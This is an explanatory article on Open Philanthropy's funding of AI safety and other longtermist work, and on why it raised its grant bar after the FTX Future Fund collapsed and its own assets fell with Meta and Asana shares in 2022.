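# Open Philanthropy's higher bar for longtermist grants after the FTX collapse

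## Who paid for AI safety work in 2022, and what is a funding bar?

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. In 2022 much of the philanthropic money for it came from Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy is an American organisation that recommends grants on behalf of a Facebook co-founder and his wife. The Future Fund was new and drew on the fortune of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. His exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and the Future Fund collapsed with it. The assets available to Open Philanthropy had also lost about half their value over the year. For about two months, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the areas both funders had supported. It then adopted a stricter standard that only about 55% of its own spending in those areas over the previous 18 months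 would have met.

### Who owned the money and who chose the grants

The money behind Open Philanthropy belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna. Some of it is personal wealth, and some is already in foundations, including the couple's own, Good Ventures. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (Sempere, 2022) charted Bloomberg's estimates of Moskovitz's fortune, and Moskovitz replied that the figures looked about right but left out roughly $3 billion in foundation assets. Open Philanthropy counts both personal and foundation money in its "available assets", which are all the capital its staff expect to be able to direct.

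Open Philanthropy employs the people who search for projects, investigate them and recommend grants. Its chief executive wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) that Open Philanthropy is not a foundation and does not ultimately control what the couple do with their wealth. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Berger recalled that in the very early days, staff got a grant approved by emailing Tuna. By 2022 staff made many decisions on their own, and the couple took a closer interest again only later. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) describes the organisation as having worked for most of its history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". An applicant in 2022 therefore had to convince a grant investigator at Open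 Philanthropy, while the total on offer depended on one couple's fortune. Open Philanthropy had little other money to draw on, as its dedicated work with other donors began only in 2024 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

Open Philanthropy's two co-chief executives split its work from mid-2021, as they describe in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*. Alexander Berger oversaw the global health and wellbeing portfolio, which includes global health, farm animal welfare and scientific research. Holden Karnofsky oversaw the longtermist portfolio, which is meant to make a very long-lasting and good future more likely.

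The longtermist portfolio held three programmes: Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness, and Effective Altruism Community Growth. (Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers.) The AI and community programmes both funded AI safety work. According to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, the AI programme supported Redwood Research, which studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and the policy work of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in 2022. The community programme paid for courses at BlueDot Impact and careers advice at 80,000 Hours, both of which bring new people into the field. Many AI grants were mid-sized. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists, among others from 2022, $365,000 to the forecasting group AI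 Impacts, $457,000 for a London training programme for new researchers, and $100,000 for the academic Jacob Steinhardt's alignment research.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy renamed the longtermist portfolio Global Catastrophic Risks, because its staff thought AI and engineered pandemics were not only long-term problems. It also renamed the community programme Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving and turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join.

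### The Future Fund

The Future Fund was the longtermist grantmaker of the FTX Foundation. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the foundation's money, and three of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, made major contributions. When the fund launched in late February 2022, it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle distribute $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). The $100 million was nearly a quarter of what Open Philanthropy had recommended in grants across all its causes in 2021.

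Four people ran the fund at first, under Nick Beckstead as chief executive, and their main aim for the year was to test ways of giving away money at scale. One was a three-week open call that drew more than 1,700 applications. Another was regranting, in which the fund gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each to spend on projects they knew about. When a regrantor proposed a grant, the fund's staff screened each proposal mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours. Staff also picked some grants themselves. In an update that June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) gave totals for each route, and the AI share of the staff's own picks can be calculated from these by subtraction.

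| Route | All grants and investments | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168, about $31 million | 60, about $11 million |
| Open call | 69, about $26 million | 15, about $5 million |
| Staff's own picks | 25, about $73 million | 1, about $4 million |
| Total | 262, about $132 million | 76, about $20 million |

Only about 15% of the money went to AI, but it was the largest category by number of grants, and regrantors had proposed roughly four in five of them. Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of a language model, received $5 million, while the researcher Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for work on AI safety. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer projects, mostly on AI safety.

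Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, writes that the Future Fund had reported awards of $160 million by 1 September 2022. Sempere attributes that sum to the whole FTX Foundation and guesses that 50% to 80% of it went to longtermist causes, which would make the Future Fund's own total much smaller. Kahn's reading fits the fund's accounts better. In June the fund had made about $132 million of grants and investments and expected to make another $25 million soon, a total of about $157 million.

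Based on the fund's grants database, it awarded an estimated $32 million for AI safety alone between February and August. The estimate leaves out later grants because recipients had to return many of them in FTX's bankruptcy. All of these figures count awards, some of which were never paid. Kahn mentions a $7.5 million pledge to the data publisher Our World in Data, whose trustees turned it down after checks on the donor. Bankman-Fried and other FTX employees had also led a $580 million funding round for the AI company Anthropic, but this was an investment in a business, and researchers could not apply for the money.

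The fund's whole team resigned on 10 November 2022. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, wrote that they could no longer process grants, that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the businesses behind the money, and that the fund would probably fail to honour many grants it had already committed. (Kahn puts the resignation on Friday 11 November, but the statement went online the evening before, American time.)

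No other grantmaker was an obvious replacement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed largely by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave roughly $18 million to all its causes in 2022, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023). *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts its AI safety spending that year at about $7 million, which was less than a quarter of what the Future Fund had awarded in about half a year. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, got about 40% of its 2022 money from Open Philanthropy. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind paid for their own safety teams, but this did little for people outside those companies. The field was small enough that a few tens of millions of dollars mattered a great deal. Skoglund and Jona cite a very rough figure of 300 full-time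 technical researchers in September 2022.

### How much Open Philanthropy was giving

Open Philanthropy recommended over $400 million in grants in 2021, and Karnofsky and Berger aimed to roughly double that in 2022 and triple it by 2025. The target covered both portfolios, and global health accounted for much of the money. For 2021 alone, Open Philanthropy had announced $300 million for the charities that GiveWell recommends. After the stock market fell, Open Philanthropy cut its plans partway through 2022 and finished the year at over $650 million, short of the doubling but far more than in any earlier year.

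Longtermist work had received about 30% of all the funding Open Philanthropy had allocated through the end of 2022. Because that share is cumulative, the longtermist budget for 2022 can't be calculated as 30% of $650 million. According to Berger, the portfolio grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff only doubled. By the end, each staff member was handling more than three times as much money.

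According to Berger, longtermist spending had for most of its history been limited more by a shortage of good projects than by a shortage of money. A funder in that position can approve nearly everything that looks worthwhile, so it has little reason to decide exactly where it would stop. By 2022 there were more projects that could use money well and less money to fund them.

### What a funding bar is

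A funding bar is the lowest value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. The grant that only just meets the bar is called the marginal grant.

Suppose a funder has $3 million and four proposals, each asking for $1 million, and expects them to do 10, 8, 5 and 3 units of good per dollar. It funds the proposals worth 10, 8 and 5. The one worth 5 is the marginal grant, the least valuable one that still gets funded, so the bar is 5. If the budget falls to $2 million, the funder drops that proposal and the bar rises to 8. A funder can therefore raise its bar without thinking any worse of the projects it drops.

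The example leaves out time. A dollar that a funder saves this year can pay for a grant next year, or in twenty years, so today's proposals also compete with ones that nobody has written yet. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, described an ideal method for longtermist giving. The funder would estimate how much each grant improves the long-run future per dollar, perhaps using the reduction in the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something about as final) as a rough stand-in. It would make the same estimate for unknown future grants, then fund whatever beat the worst grant it would otherwise ever make. Karnofsky did not think anyone could yet do this well enough to rely on. He had tried it and seen others try, and the results had never persuaded him to depart from what less formal methods recommended.

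Numbers are easier to come by in global health, and Open Philanthropy states its bar there as a figure, which it roughly doubled after its assets fell. Berger said the new bar required each dollar to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or about $50 for an extra year of healthy life. The assumptions behind the figure are disputable, but a charity that distributes bednets can at least estimate whether its next grant would clear the bar.

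In November 2022, Open Philanthropy's longtermist grantmakers, including those funding AI safety, worked from general guidance about which requests to fund generously, which to consider carefully and which to reject. Applicants had no comparable figure to measure a proposal against. To raise the bar, Open Philanthropy had to rewrite the guidance so that some requests it would once have funded generously would get closer scrutiny or less money, and some it would once have considered would be rejected. When it announced on 10 November that the bar would go up, its leadership did not yet know by how much, or whether the change would affect many projects or only a few.

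## How far did Good Ventures' assets fall, and how much of that was Meta?

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half over 2022 and had recovered about half of that loss by March 2024. Its staff published these changes as percentages, without a dollar total or a breakdown by holding, so readers have to work out how much of the loss came from Meta using share prices, company filings and a few remarks by people who knew the answer.

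### What Open Philanthropy reported

On 5 July, Berger and Favaloro (2022) wrote in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* that available assets had fallen by about 40% since the end of 2021, which they blamed on the stock market. The decline was one reason Open Philanthropy gave GiveWell's charities less that year than it had planned. Moskovitz and Tuna still meant to give away virtually all of their wealth within their lifetimes. In his review of the full year, Berger put the loss at "almost half". In March 2024 he called it roughly half, and wrote that assets were still about 25% below their level at the end of 2021.

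Good Ventures' assets were at about 60% of their end-of-2021 value by July 2022, 50% by December and 75% in Berger's account of March 2024. Most of the decline came before July 2022, four months before FTX collapsed. In his post of 10 November 2022, Karnofsky wrote that available capital had fallen over the past year, partly because of Meta, but he gave no percentage.

### Meta's share price

Meta is Facebook's parent company. Its closing prices on the dates that matter here were:

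| Date | Closing price | Change since the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2021 | $336.35 | |
| 27 October 2022 | $97.94 | −71% |
| 10 November 2022 (Open Philanthropy announces its pause) | $111.87 | −67% |
| 30 December 2022 | $120.34 | −64% |
| 30 January 2023 (Open Philanthropy ends its pause) | $147.06 | −56% |
| 29 December 2023 | $353.96 | +5% |

Rising interest rates hurt most shares in 2022, especially technology shares. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 19%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 33%. Meta also had problems of its own. Apple had begun letting iPhone users refuse tracking, which made Facebook's advertising less valuable. TikTok was competing for users' time, and Meta was spending more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality. Much of the fall in Meta's shares followed two earnings reports. The shares fell 26% on 3 February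 2022, after Meta reported Facebook's first drop in daily users, and nearly 25% on 27 October, after it reported shrinking revenue and plans to spend more.

Meta's shares had their lowest close, $88.91, on 3 November, a week before Karnofsky announced the pause. Meta then cut 11,000 jobs, and its shares rose 23% on 2 February 2023, three days after Karnofsky announced the new bar. Open Philanthropy therefore reconsidered its bar when Meta's share price was very near its low, before most of the rebound.

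### Moskovitz's other company

Asana fell further than Meta. Moskovitz, then its chief executive, paid $100 a share on 1 December 2021, according to a disclosure form in FinancialReports' *Asana, Inc. Director's Dealing 2021* (2021). The price was $52.48 at the end of January 2022, according to Asana's *2022 Proxy Statement* (2022), and had recovered to between $70 and $73 by mid-February. Asana's finance chief sold some shares at $13.65 on 21 December 2022, according to FinancialReports' *Asana, Inc. — Director's Dealing 2022* (2022). These prices are consistent with a fall of about 80% over the 2022 calendar year.

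Moskovitz kept buying Asana shares as the price fell. The trades PortfolioSavvy (2022) lists for 16 February alone total about $24 million. In September he bought 19.3 million new shares directly from the company for $350 million, or $18.16 each (Asana, 2022). By late December those shares were worth about $263 million. Buying shares at the market price doesn't itself reduce the buyer's wealth, but these purchases put more of the couple's money into a stock that kept falling.

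Moskovitz's total holding is harder to determine. After the February trades he directly held about 18.2 million Class A shares, worth about $1.3 billion at that week's prices. That leaves out Class B shares and anything he held through trusts. Asana (2022) reported 85.5 million Class B shares outstanding that March. If he had owned all of them, the two blocks together would have been worth about $7.5 billion in February and $1.4 billion in late December. His loss on these two blocks was therefore somewhere between $1 billion and $6 billion, and even the low end is more than Open Philanthropy gave away in 2022.

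### What mix of holdings loses half its value?

Karnofsky wrote on 10 November 2022 that Meta was not as large a part of the couple's portfolio as some people seemed to assume. Berger wrote later that Meta drove "much — but by no means all" of the swing in available assets. Neither gave a number. Arithmetic can narrow the range, though the portfolio mixes below are hypothetical and not drawn from any disclosure by Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz.

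Suppose that at the end of 2021 a fraction *m* of the assets was in Meta and a fraction *a* in Asana, and that everything else moved with the S&P 500. Suppose also that nobody bought, sold or gave anything away during the year. Meta lost 64.2%, Asana about 80% and the index 19.4%, so the total halves when

0.642*m* + 0.80*a* + 0.194(1 − *m* − *a*) = 0.50

Many mixes satisfy this. Here are four of them:

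| Asana, end of 2021 | Meta, end of 2021 | Everything else, end of 2021 | Part of the loss due to Meta | Meta's share of what was left, end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 32% | 88% | 49% |
| 10% | 55% | 35% | 70% | 39% |
| 20% | 41% | 39% | 53% | 30% |
| 30% | 28% | 42% | 36% | 20% |

If none of the assets were in Asana, more than two thirds would have to have been in Meta, and Meta would account for nearly nine tenths of the loss. That is hard to reconcile with "by no means all". If 30% were in Asana, Meta would account for only about a third of the loss, which seems a little low for "much". Berger's wording best fits the two middle rows, where Meta made up roughly 40% to 55% of the assets before the fall.

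Karnofsky's remark is also consistent with these rows. He was describing the portfolio in November 2022, after Meta had lost two thirds of its value. A couple who began the year with 41% of their money in Meta and sold no shares would have ended it with about 30% there. So Meta could have been a modest part of the portfolio when he wrote and still have been the main reason the portfolio had shrunk.

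The weakest assumption is about the other holdings. If they were mostly technology shares and fell by a third, like the Nasdaq, a portfolio with 10% in Asana would have lost half its value with only about 39% in Meta. If they were mostly private investments whose stated value did not change, the share in Meta would have to be about 65%. The July figure doesn't help much in choosing between the mixes, because all four rows give a loss of between 42% and 46% by the end of June 2022, when Meta was down 52%, the S&P 500 21% and Asana about 75%. That is slightly worse than the 40% Open Philanthropy reported, but close enough for such a crude model.

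### Why outside estimates disagree

Forbes and Bloomberg both publish running estimates of billionaires' fortunes, and in November 2022 their figures for Moskovitz were far apart. He said that month that Bloomberg's estimate was close, apart from about $3 billion in foundations, and that the Forbes figure was about half of Bloomberg's. He did not explain the gap.

A likely cause is that outsiders can look up a share price but have to guess what a founder did with the proceeds of shares he sold years ago. Someone who assumes he invested them well will estimate a much larger fortune than someone who counts mainly the stock he is still known to own. Ten days before Moskovitz's message, Karnofsky had warned that public reports substantially understated the couple's resources, partly because they left out money already in foundations. That warning applies much more to Forbes than to Bloomberg.

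Leaving out the foundations also distorts the percentage. Suppose a couple has $20 billion of personal wealth, which falls by 60%, and $4 billion in a foundation, which falls by 5%. A list that covers only personal wealth would show a 60% loss, but the couple's total would have fallen by 51%, from $24 billion to $11.8 billion. An accurate chart of Moskovitz's personal fortune can therefore overstate the percentage fall in Open Philanthropy's available assets.

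### Why the foundation's tax filings can't settle it

Good Ventures Foundation has to publish its accounts every year, which makes them look like the obvious place to find the loss. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* collects the figures:

| Year to 30 June | Gifts received | Spent on charitable purposes | Total assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $270 million | $168 million | $4.38 billion |
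| 2022 | $170 million | $344 million | $4.00 billion |
| 2023 | $1,911 million | $338 million | $5.86 billion |
| 2024 | $801 million | $377 million | $7.94 billion |

These totals fell by 9% and then rose by 47%, but they cover only part of the couple's charitable fortune. They leave out the couple's personal wealth, where most of the fall must have happened. The accounts also run from July to June, so the losses of calendar 2022 are split across two filings. The rise in the year to June 2023 came from new gifts of $1.91 billion, slightly more than the whole increase in assets. Available assets include money held by both the couple and the foundation, so the total stays the same when Moskovitz gives shares to his own foundation.

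The filings still show how the foundation's own investments did. In the year to June 2022, its net assets fell by $433 million. It received $170 million in gifts and had $406 million of expenses, mostly grants, so it lost a little under $200 million on investments, or less than 5% of its net assets at the start of the year. Meta's shares lost more than half their value over the same twelve months, so the foundation can hardly have held much Meta stock. If available assets as a whole halved, the couple's personal holdings must have fallen by more than half.

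The filings also suggest that Moskovitz's figure of about $3 billion was a loose one. This foundation alone had $4.0 billion in June 2022.

### The move out of Meta

The largest gift in these accounts came on 15 June 2023, when Moskovitz gave the foundation $1.907 billion of publicly traded securities. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* does not name the company or companies, but other entries suggest the gift was Meta stock. In the year the return covers, the foundation sold about $2.01 billion of listed securities that had cost $235 million, the kind of gain a founder has on his own company's stock. Its gain on all the assets it sold was $1.81 billion for tax purposes but only $7 million on its own books, as one would expect if it recorded the donated shares at their market price and sold them almost at once.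 Two weeks after the gift, its list of stocks included large positions in Microsoft and Nvidia and $37.9 million of Asana, but no Meta.

If the shares were Meta's, selling them through the foundation kept the tax low. The foundation paid 1.39% on its investment income, including gains, whereas an individual who sold the same shares would have owed federal tax at more than 20%. The sale would also be a large example of the diversification Berger described in March 2024. He wrote that Moskovitz had continued to move gradually out of Meta, which left both him and Open Philanthropy less exposed to swings in its price.

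Diversifying also helps explain why available assets were still 25% down when Meta had fully recovered. The mix with 41% in Meta and 20% in Asana, again assuming nobody touched it, would have been about 13% below its starting value at the end of 2023. Meta was 5% above its price two years earlier and the S&P 500 was level, but Asana, at about $19, was still down by roughly three quarters. Open Philanthropy had also recommended about $1.4 billion in grants over those two years, which accounts for some of the remaining gap. Taxes may account for some more, as may any Meta shares that Moskovitz sold before the price recovered. By the week Berger's review appeared, Meta was trading at just under $500, and the same untouched mix would have been worth more than at the end of 2021, before subtracting any grants. Berger did not say when he had valued the assets. If it was close to publication, then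 either Moskovitz had sold a good deal of Meta as the price rose, or Meta had been a smaller part of the total than the middle rows suggest.

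## Why did the loss of FTX money raise Open Philanthropy's own bar?

The loss of FTX money raised Open Philanthropy's bar because more people needed Open Philanthropy's money. With the Future Fund gone, Karnofsky expected to consider "a substantially larger set of funding opportunities", and a funder with more proposals and the same budget has to turn down a larger share of them. He also cited a fall in available capital and growth in both the longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's own rate of spending as reasons for a higher bar. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX itself, as Karnofsky (2022) wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* on the day he announced the pause. Berger later added that Open Philanthropy had never received a donation from FTX, the Future Fund or anyone who worked there.

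### Funding down a ranked list

Berger and Favaloro had set out the general logic in July 2022, when they explained a change in global health funding. Suppose a funder could list every grant it might make over the next 50 years and rank them by expected good per dollar. It sets aside money for grants from the top of the list down until the money runs out. The last grant it can afford sets the bar. If the funder's assets shrink, the money runs out further up the list, so the bar rises. Nobody can write such a list in practice, so Open Philanthropy used a rough simulation for global health.

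Other funders affect the bar because they pay for some of the grants on the list. Suppose ten projects cost $10 million each and are worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 unit of good. Two funders who agree on the ranking have $50 million and $30 million. Together they fund the best eight projects, so the bar is 3. The table shows what happens as setbacks accumulate for the first funder.

| What happens | Money left | Projects funded | Bar |
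|---|---|---|---|
| Both funders are active | $80 million | 8 | 3 |
| The second funder leaves | $50 million | 5 | 6 |
| The first funder loses $10 million | $40 million | 4 | 7 |
| Two new projects apply, worth 9 and 8 | $40 million | 4 | 8 |

Suppose the first funder had been supporting the projects worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 3, and the second funder those worth 9, 7 and 5. When the second funder leaves, the first still has all of its $50 million, but it can now do more good by funding the projects worth 9 and 7 instead of its own grantees worth 4 and 3. The switch would raise the good its grants produce from 31 units to 40, but two of its five original grantees would lose their money because a different funder failed.

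The example oversimplifies in at least one respect, since real funders disagree about rankings. Karnofsky promised only that Open Philanthropy would consider FTX grantees who worked in its focus areas and judge them alongside everyone else.

The same mechanism had worked in the other direction while FTX seemed rich. Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford. Berger recalled that the proposal arrived when FTX was making huge commitments, which made money look more abundant and lowered Open Philanthropy's own bar. The grant would not have cleared the bar Open Philanthropy adopted after the collapse, and it later asked the venue's owner to sell. Berger didn't think this alone was a big problem. If none of a funder's grants look worse once expected funding halves, he argued, the funder wasn't spending aggressively enough before. (He did regret not objecting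 to the purchase, because of the harm it did to the reputation of effective altruism.)

### How much more is a marginal dollar worth?

Berger roughly estimated the effect in March 2024. Before the collapse, Open Philanthropy had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars to reduce global catastrophic risks, a forecast he called very wrong in hindsight. Without that money, Open Philanthropy's estimate of all future funding for the field fell by more than half. If returns are logarithmic, as Berger assumed, the value of a marginal dollar should then more than double.

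Returns are logarithmic when each doubling of a field's funding adds the same amount of good. If *F* is the field's total funding and *k* is a constant, then

total good = *k* ln *F*

good done by one more dollar = *k*/*F*

If *F* halves, the second quantity doubles. For small changes, a 1% cut in funding makes the marginal dollar about 1% more valuable.

Open Philanthropy uses this curve by default in areas where it lacks clear data. The argument for it goes back to Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour*. Cotton-Barratt had found that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefit of working on it often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent. For example, if a problem is about equally likely to take $1 million, $10 million or $100 million to solve, each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same chance of success. Cotton-Barratt then considered whole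 areas made up of many such problems, like a research field or a lobbying effort for several related policies.

The doubling depends heavily on that choice of curve. In the more general isoelastic family, the value of the marginal dollar is proportional to *F*^(−η), so returns fall off faster when η is larger. Logarithmic returns are the case where η is 1. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell's charities. On that curve, halving the funding would make the marginal dollar only about 30% more valuable. Returns probably fall off faster for AI safety research than for bednets, because the research depends on a small supply of trained people, but nobody has measured how much faster.

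Open Philanthropy's bar rose because a forecast had been wrong. Fortune (2022) reported that estimates had at one point put Bankman-Fried's wealth at more than $22 billion. To grant tens of billions, he would have had to give nearly all of that to one field or keep getting richer. Since the money was never going to arrive, the marginal dollar had been worth more all along than Open Philanthropy thought. The collapse showed its grantmakers that their bar in early 2022 had been too low.

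The Future Fund's actual awards suggest a similar proportion, though. Haydn Belfield, commenting under *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, counted about $235 million of longtermist grants from Open Philanthropy since July 2021, or roughly $157 million a year. The Future Fund had awarded about that much in its first half-year. Current giving alone would therefore have suggested that the field had lost at least half its money.

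### Which cause weighed most?

The timing suggests that FTX's collapse led Open Philanthropy to raise its longtermist bar. Open Philanthropy's assets were already down about 40% in July 2022, and it raised its bar for global health then, but it did not announce a higher bar for longtermist work until the week FTX failed. When Karnofsky explained the new longtermist bar in January 2023, he attributed it to "the decline in other funding available" and to growth in the longtermist community and related fields such as AI alignment. He did not mention the fall in assets in that sentence, but he quoted his November remarks about it, and the capital available still determined how much Open Philanthropy thought it could spend each year.

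A simple calculation also suggests that the FTX collapse raised the bar more than the fall in Open Philanthropy's assets did. Suppose that just before the collapse, Open Philanthropy expected to give the field 10 units of money and expected the Future Fund to give another 10. (That is the smallest Future Fund share consistent with Berger's account, if nobody else gave anything.) Before its assets halved, Open Philanthropy would have expected to give 20 units, for a total of 30. The fall in assets reduces the total from 30 to 20, which makes the marginal dollar 1.5 times as valuable if returns are logarithmic. The collapse then reduces the total from 20 to 10, which doubles the marginal dollar's value. The asset effect is probably smaller than this, because Open Philanthropy thought a loss of assets should fall more heavily on its global health portfolio.

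Growth in the number of good applicants is harder to rank against the other causes. According to Berger, fundable opportunities above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, with early signs of a slowdown by 2024. If the number of good projects rises by half while the budget stays the same, the marginal dollar becomes about 1.5 times as valuable. One year of growth would then matter about as much as the entire asset fall, and two years would matter more than the loss of FTX. But this growth was gradual and Open Philanthropy had seen it coming, so it can explain why the bar would need to keep rising but not why Open Philanthropy had to reconsider everything in a single week in November. The loss of FTX money was the main reason for that sudden reconsideration.

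The bar may have risen less than Berger's argument implies. When Benjamin Todd asked whether the marginal grant was now two or three times as good as before, Karnofsky replied that he had no good answer, because such estimates are so hard to make for longtermist grants. As a crude estimate, if returns to Open Philanthropy's own grants are logarithmic, a bar that only 55% of past spending would clear is about 1.8 times the old one (1 divided by 0.55). This is somewhat less than the loss of FTX alone should have produced. One possible reason is that Open Philanthropy had never lowered its bar as far as its own forecast of FTX money would have justified.

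### The same thing in global health

The mid-2022 change to Open Philanthropy's global health bar is a useful comparison because FTX played no part in it. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give GiveWell's recommended charities $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023. In July 2022 it reduced the 2022 amount to $350 million. Its new global health bar was between 1,100x and 1,200x, where 1x is the good done by giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

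The fall in assets was the main reason for the cut, but not the only reason for the higher bar. Berger and Favaloro also credited GiveWell with finding more good projects than expected. They had expected it to find about $430 million of opportunities at least eight times as cost-effective as giving cash to very poor people, and it was on course to find at least $600 million. Both changes raised the bar, but the fall in assets reduced GiveWell's allocation while the additional projects increased it, which is why the planned amount fell by 30% when assets had fallen by 40%.

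GiveWell then expected to raise its own bar from six times as good as cash to ten times. Its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, wrote in GiveWell (2022) that it had about $750 million of projects at least six times as good as cash, but now expected to receive only $500 million to $600 million, partly because Open Philanthropy was giving less than planned. GiveWell was in much the same position that July as Open Philanthropy would be in November. In each case, another large funder had less to give, so the organization's own marginal grant had to be better.

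Berger argues that a fall in assets hurts global health more than work on catastrophic risks because global health grants cluster near the bar. Catastrophic risk grants are more spread out, with some far above the bar and others, which Open Philanthropy doesn't fund, far below it. Berger and Favaloro illustrated the point with two charities inside the global health portfolio. A charity that distributes bednets might use its first $10 million at 1,100x and its next $10 million at 1,000x, because it can expand to a district with slightly less malaria. A charity that researches malaria treatments might use its first $10 million at 2,000x and its next $10 million at 500x, because there aren't enough specialists to hire. Raising the bar from 950x to 1,050x would halve the bednet charity's funding but wouldn't affect the research charity's.

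According to the isoelastic curves, if the bar rises by 10%, spending should fall by about 22% on work with an η of 0.375 and by about 9% on work with logarithmic returns. The same curves provide a check on the July figure. Berger later said that the global health bar had roughly doubled, to about 2,000x, which implies that it started near 1,000x. On GiveWell's curve, a 40% fall in funding raises the value of the marginal dollar by about 21%, to roughly 1,210x. That is close to the top of the range Open Philanthropy chose, even before allowing for the better projects GiveWell had found.

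Most of the doubling came a year later. In 2023 Open Philanthropy raised the bar from 1,100x–1,200x to slightly over 2,000x and cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year. By then its assets were down about a third from the end of 2021, but they had been down more in July 2022, so the fall in assets can't fully explain the second increase. Open Philanthropy gave two other reasons. Its newer programmes, in areas such as air quality and aid policy, had found better uses for the money, and it now planned to give less to global health than it had once expected because work on catastrophic risks looked more promising. Berger said the loss of the Future Fund was one reason that work looked more promising, so FTX's collapse also raised the global health bar, indirectly and with a delay.

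Will Aldred, commenting on Karnofsky's November post, had proposed moving some global health money to longtermist work for roughly this reason. Readers split almost evenly on the idea, and Karnofsky had said only that he expected no immediate change to global health. By January 2026, Coefficient Giving had decided to renew and increase its funding for GiveWell (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

Open Philanthropy applies even a numerical bar loosely. It explained that GiveWell comes fairly close to ranking all its grants and funding from the top. Open Philanthropy's own global health staff work mainly within annual programme budgets, and about 75% of their projected spending for 2024 was already committed to those budgets. Open Philanthropy's leaders expected to keep approving some grants that they personally thought were below the bar.

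### Was it right to raise the bar at all?

Some readers of Karnofsky's November post thought Open Philanthropy should respond to the collapse by spending more. A commenter named Jakob pointed out that Open Philanthropy had long complained of a shortage of good projects that were ready to start, and that there were now plenty that had already begun work and been vetted by people whose judgement it trusted. He also thought a funder of last resort would do good beyond the projects themselves, because abrupt cuts would drive founders away and deter potential ones.

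James Ozden replied that the Future Fund had vetted its projects against a lower bar when money was plentiful, so its approval didn't show that a project was good enough now. Some projects might never find another funder, so a bridging grant could become permanent. He suggested three-month exit grants to help people move on. He thought that if the weakest 20% of FTX's projects weren't worth funding, effective altruists of all people should accept that they would close. Michael Dickens thought both of them were right, in that Open Philanthropy had more projects ready to fund but still needed a higher bar because there was less money in total.

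The invented example supports Dickens's position well. The first funder could bring forward $20 million from next year and fund seven projects instead of five, which would lower its bar from 6 to 4. The two extra projects are worth 5 and 4. If the second funder has gone for good, next year's bar will also be about 6, so the first funder would be giving up projects worth 6 or more to pay for them. Spending early makes sense only if something about the present is temporary. Jakob's point about disruption meets that condition, since a good team that breaks up in December is hard to reassemble in June, but it supports only quick help for the strongest stranded projects, not keeping the old bar for everyone.

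A broader case for spending faster does not depend on FTX. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) was published two and a half weeks before Karnofsky's post. It models a single funder that divides its money each year between safety research, influence over AI developers and savings to maximise the chance that advanced AI goes well. Under most of their assumptions, the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of its capital a year, with the highest rates when advanced AI is near. Cook and Corlouer estimate actual spending at 3% or less. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a different model, in which the best rate stays at or below 5% a year even if advanced AI arrives soon.

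Cook and Corlouer's results give less support to spending more *because of* the collapse. In their model, a funder with much less money should spend a smaller share of it each year. They assume that a little preparation for advanced AI achieves almost nothing and that the gains become steep only after a good deal of preparation, so a poorer funder does better to save until it can pay for that much. An extra dollar is still worth more when the funder has less money. Each extra $400 million raises the chance of success by about 2 percentage points between $2 billion and the $4 billion they assume is available, compared with about 1.4 points between $4 billion and $6 billion.

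Karnofsky answered a similar challenge in March 2023, when readers asked why Open Philanthropy wasn't planning to spend its money within a decade if advanced AI might arrive that soon. He wanted to keep capital for a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, when it would be clearer what to fund. He also thought that even a 10% to 25% chance of AI taking longer was some reason to hold money back. He wrote that faster spending could still be right if the grants below the new bar were good enough, but he and his colleagues had looked over the ranked list and didn't think they were.

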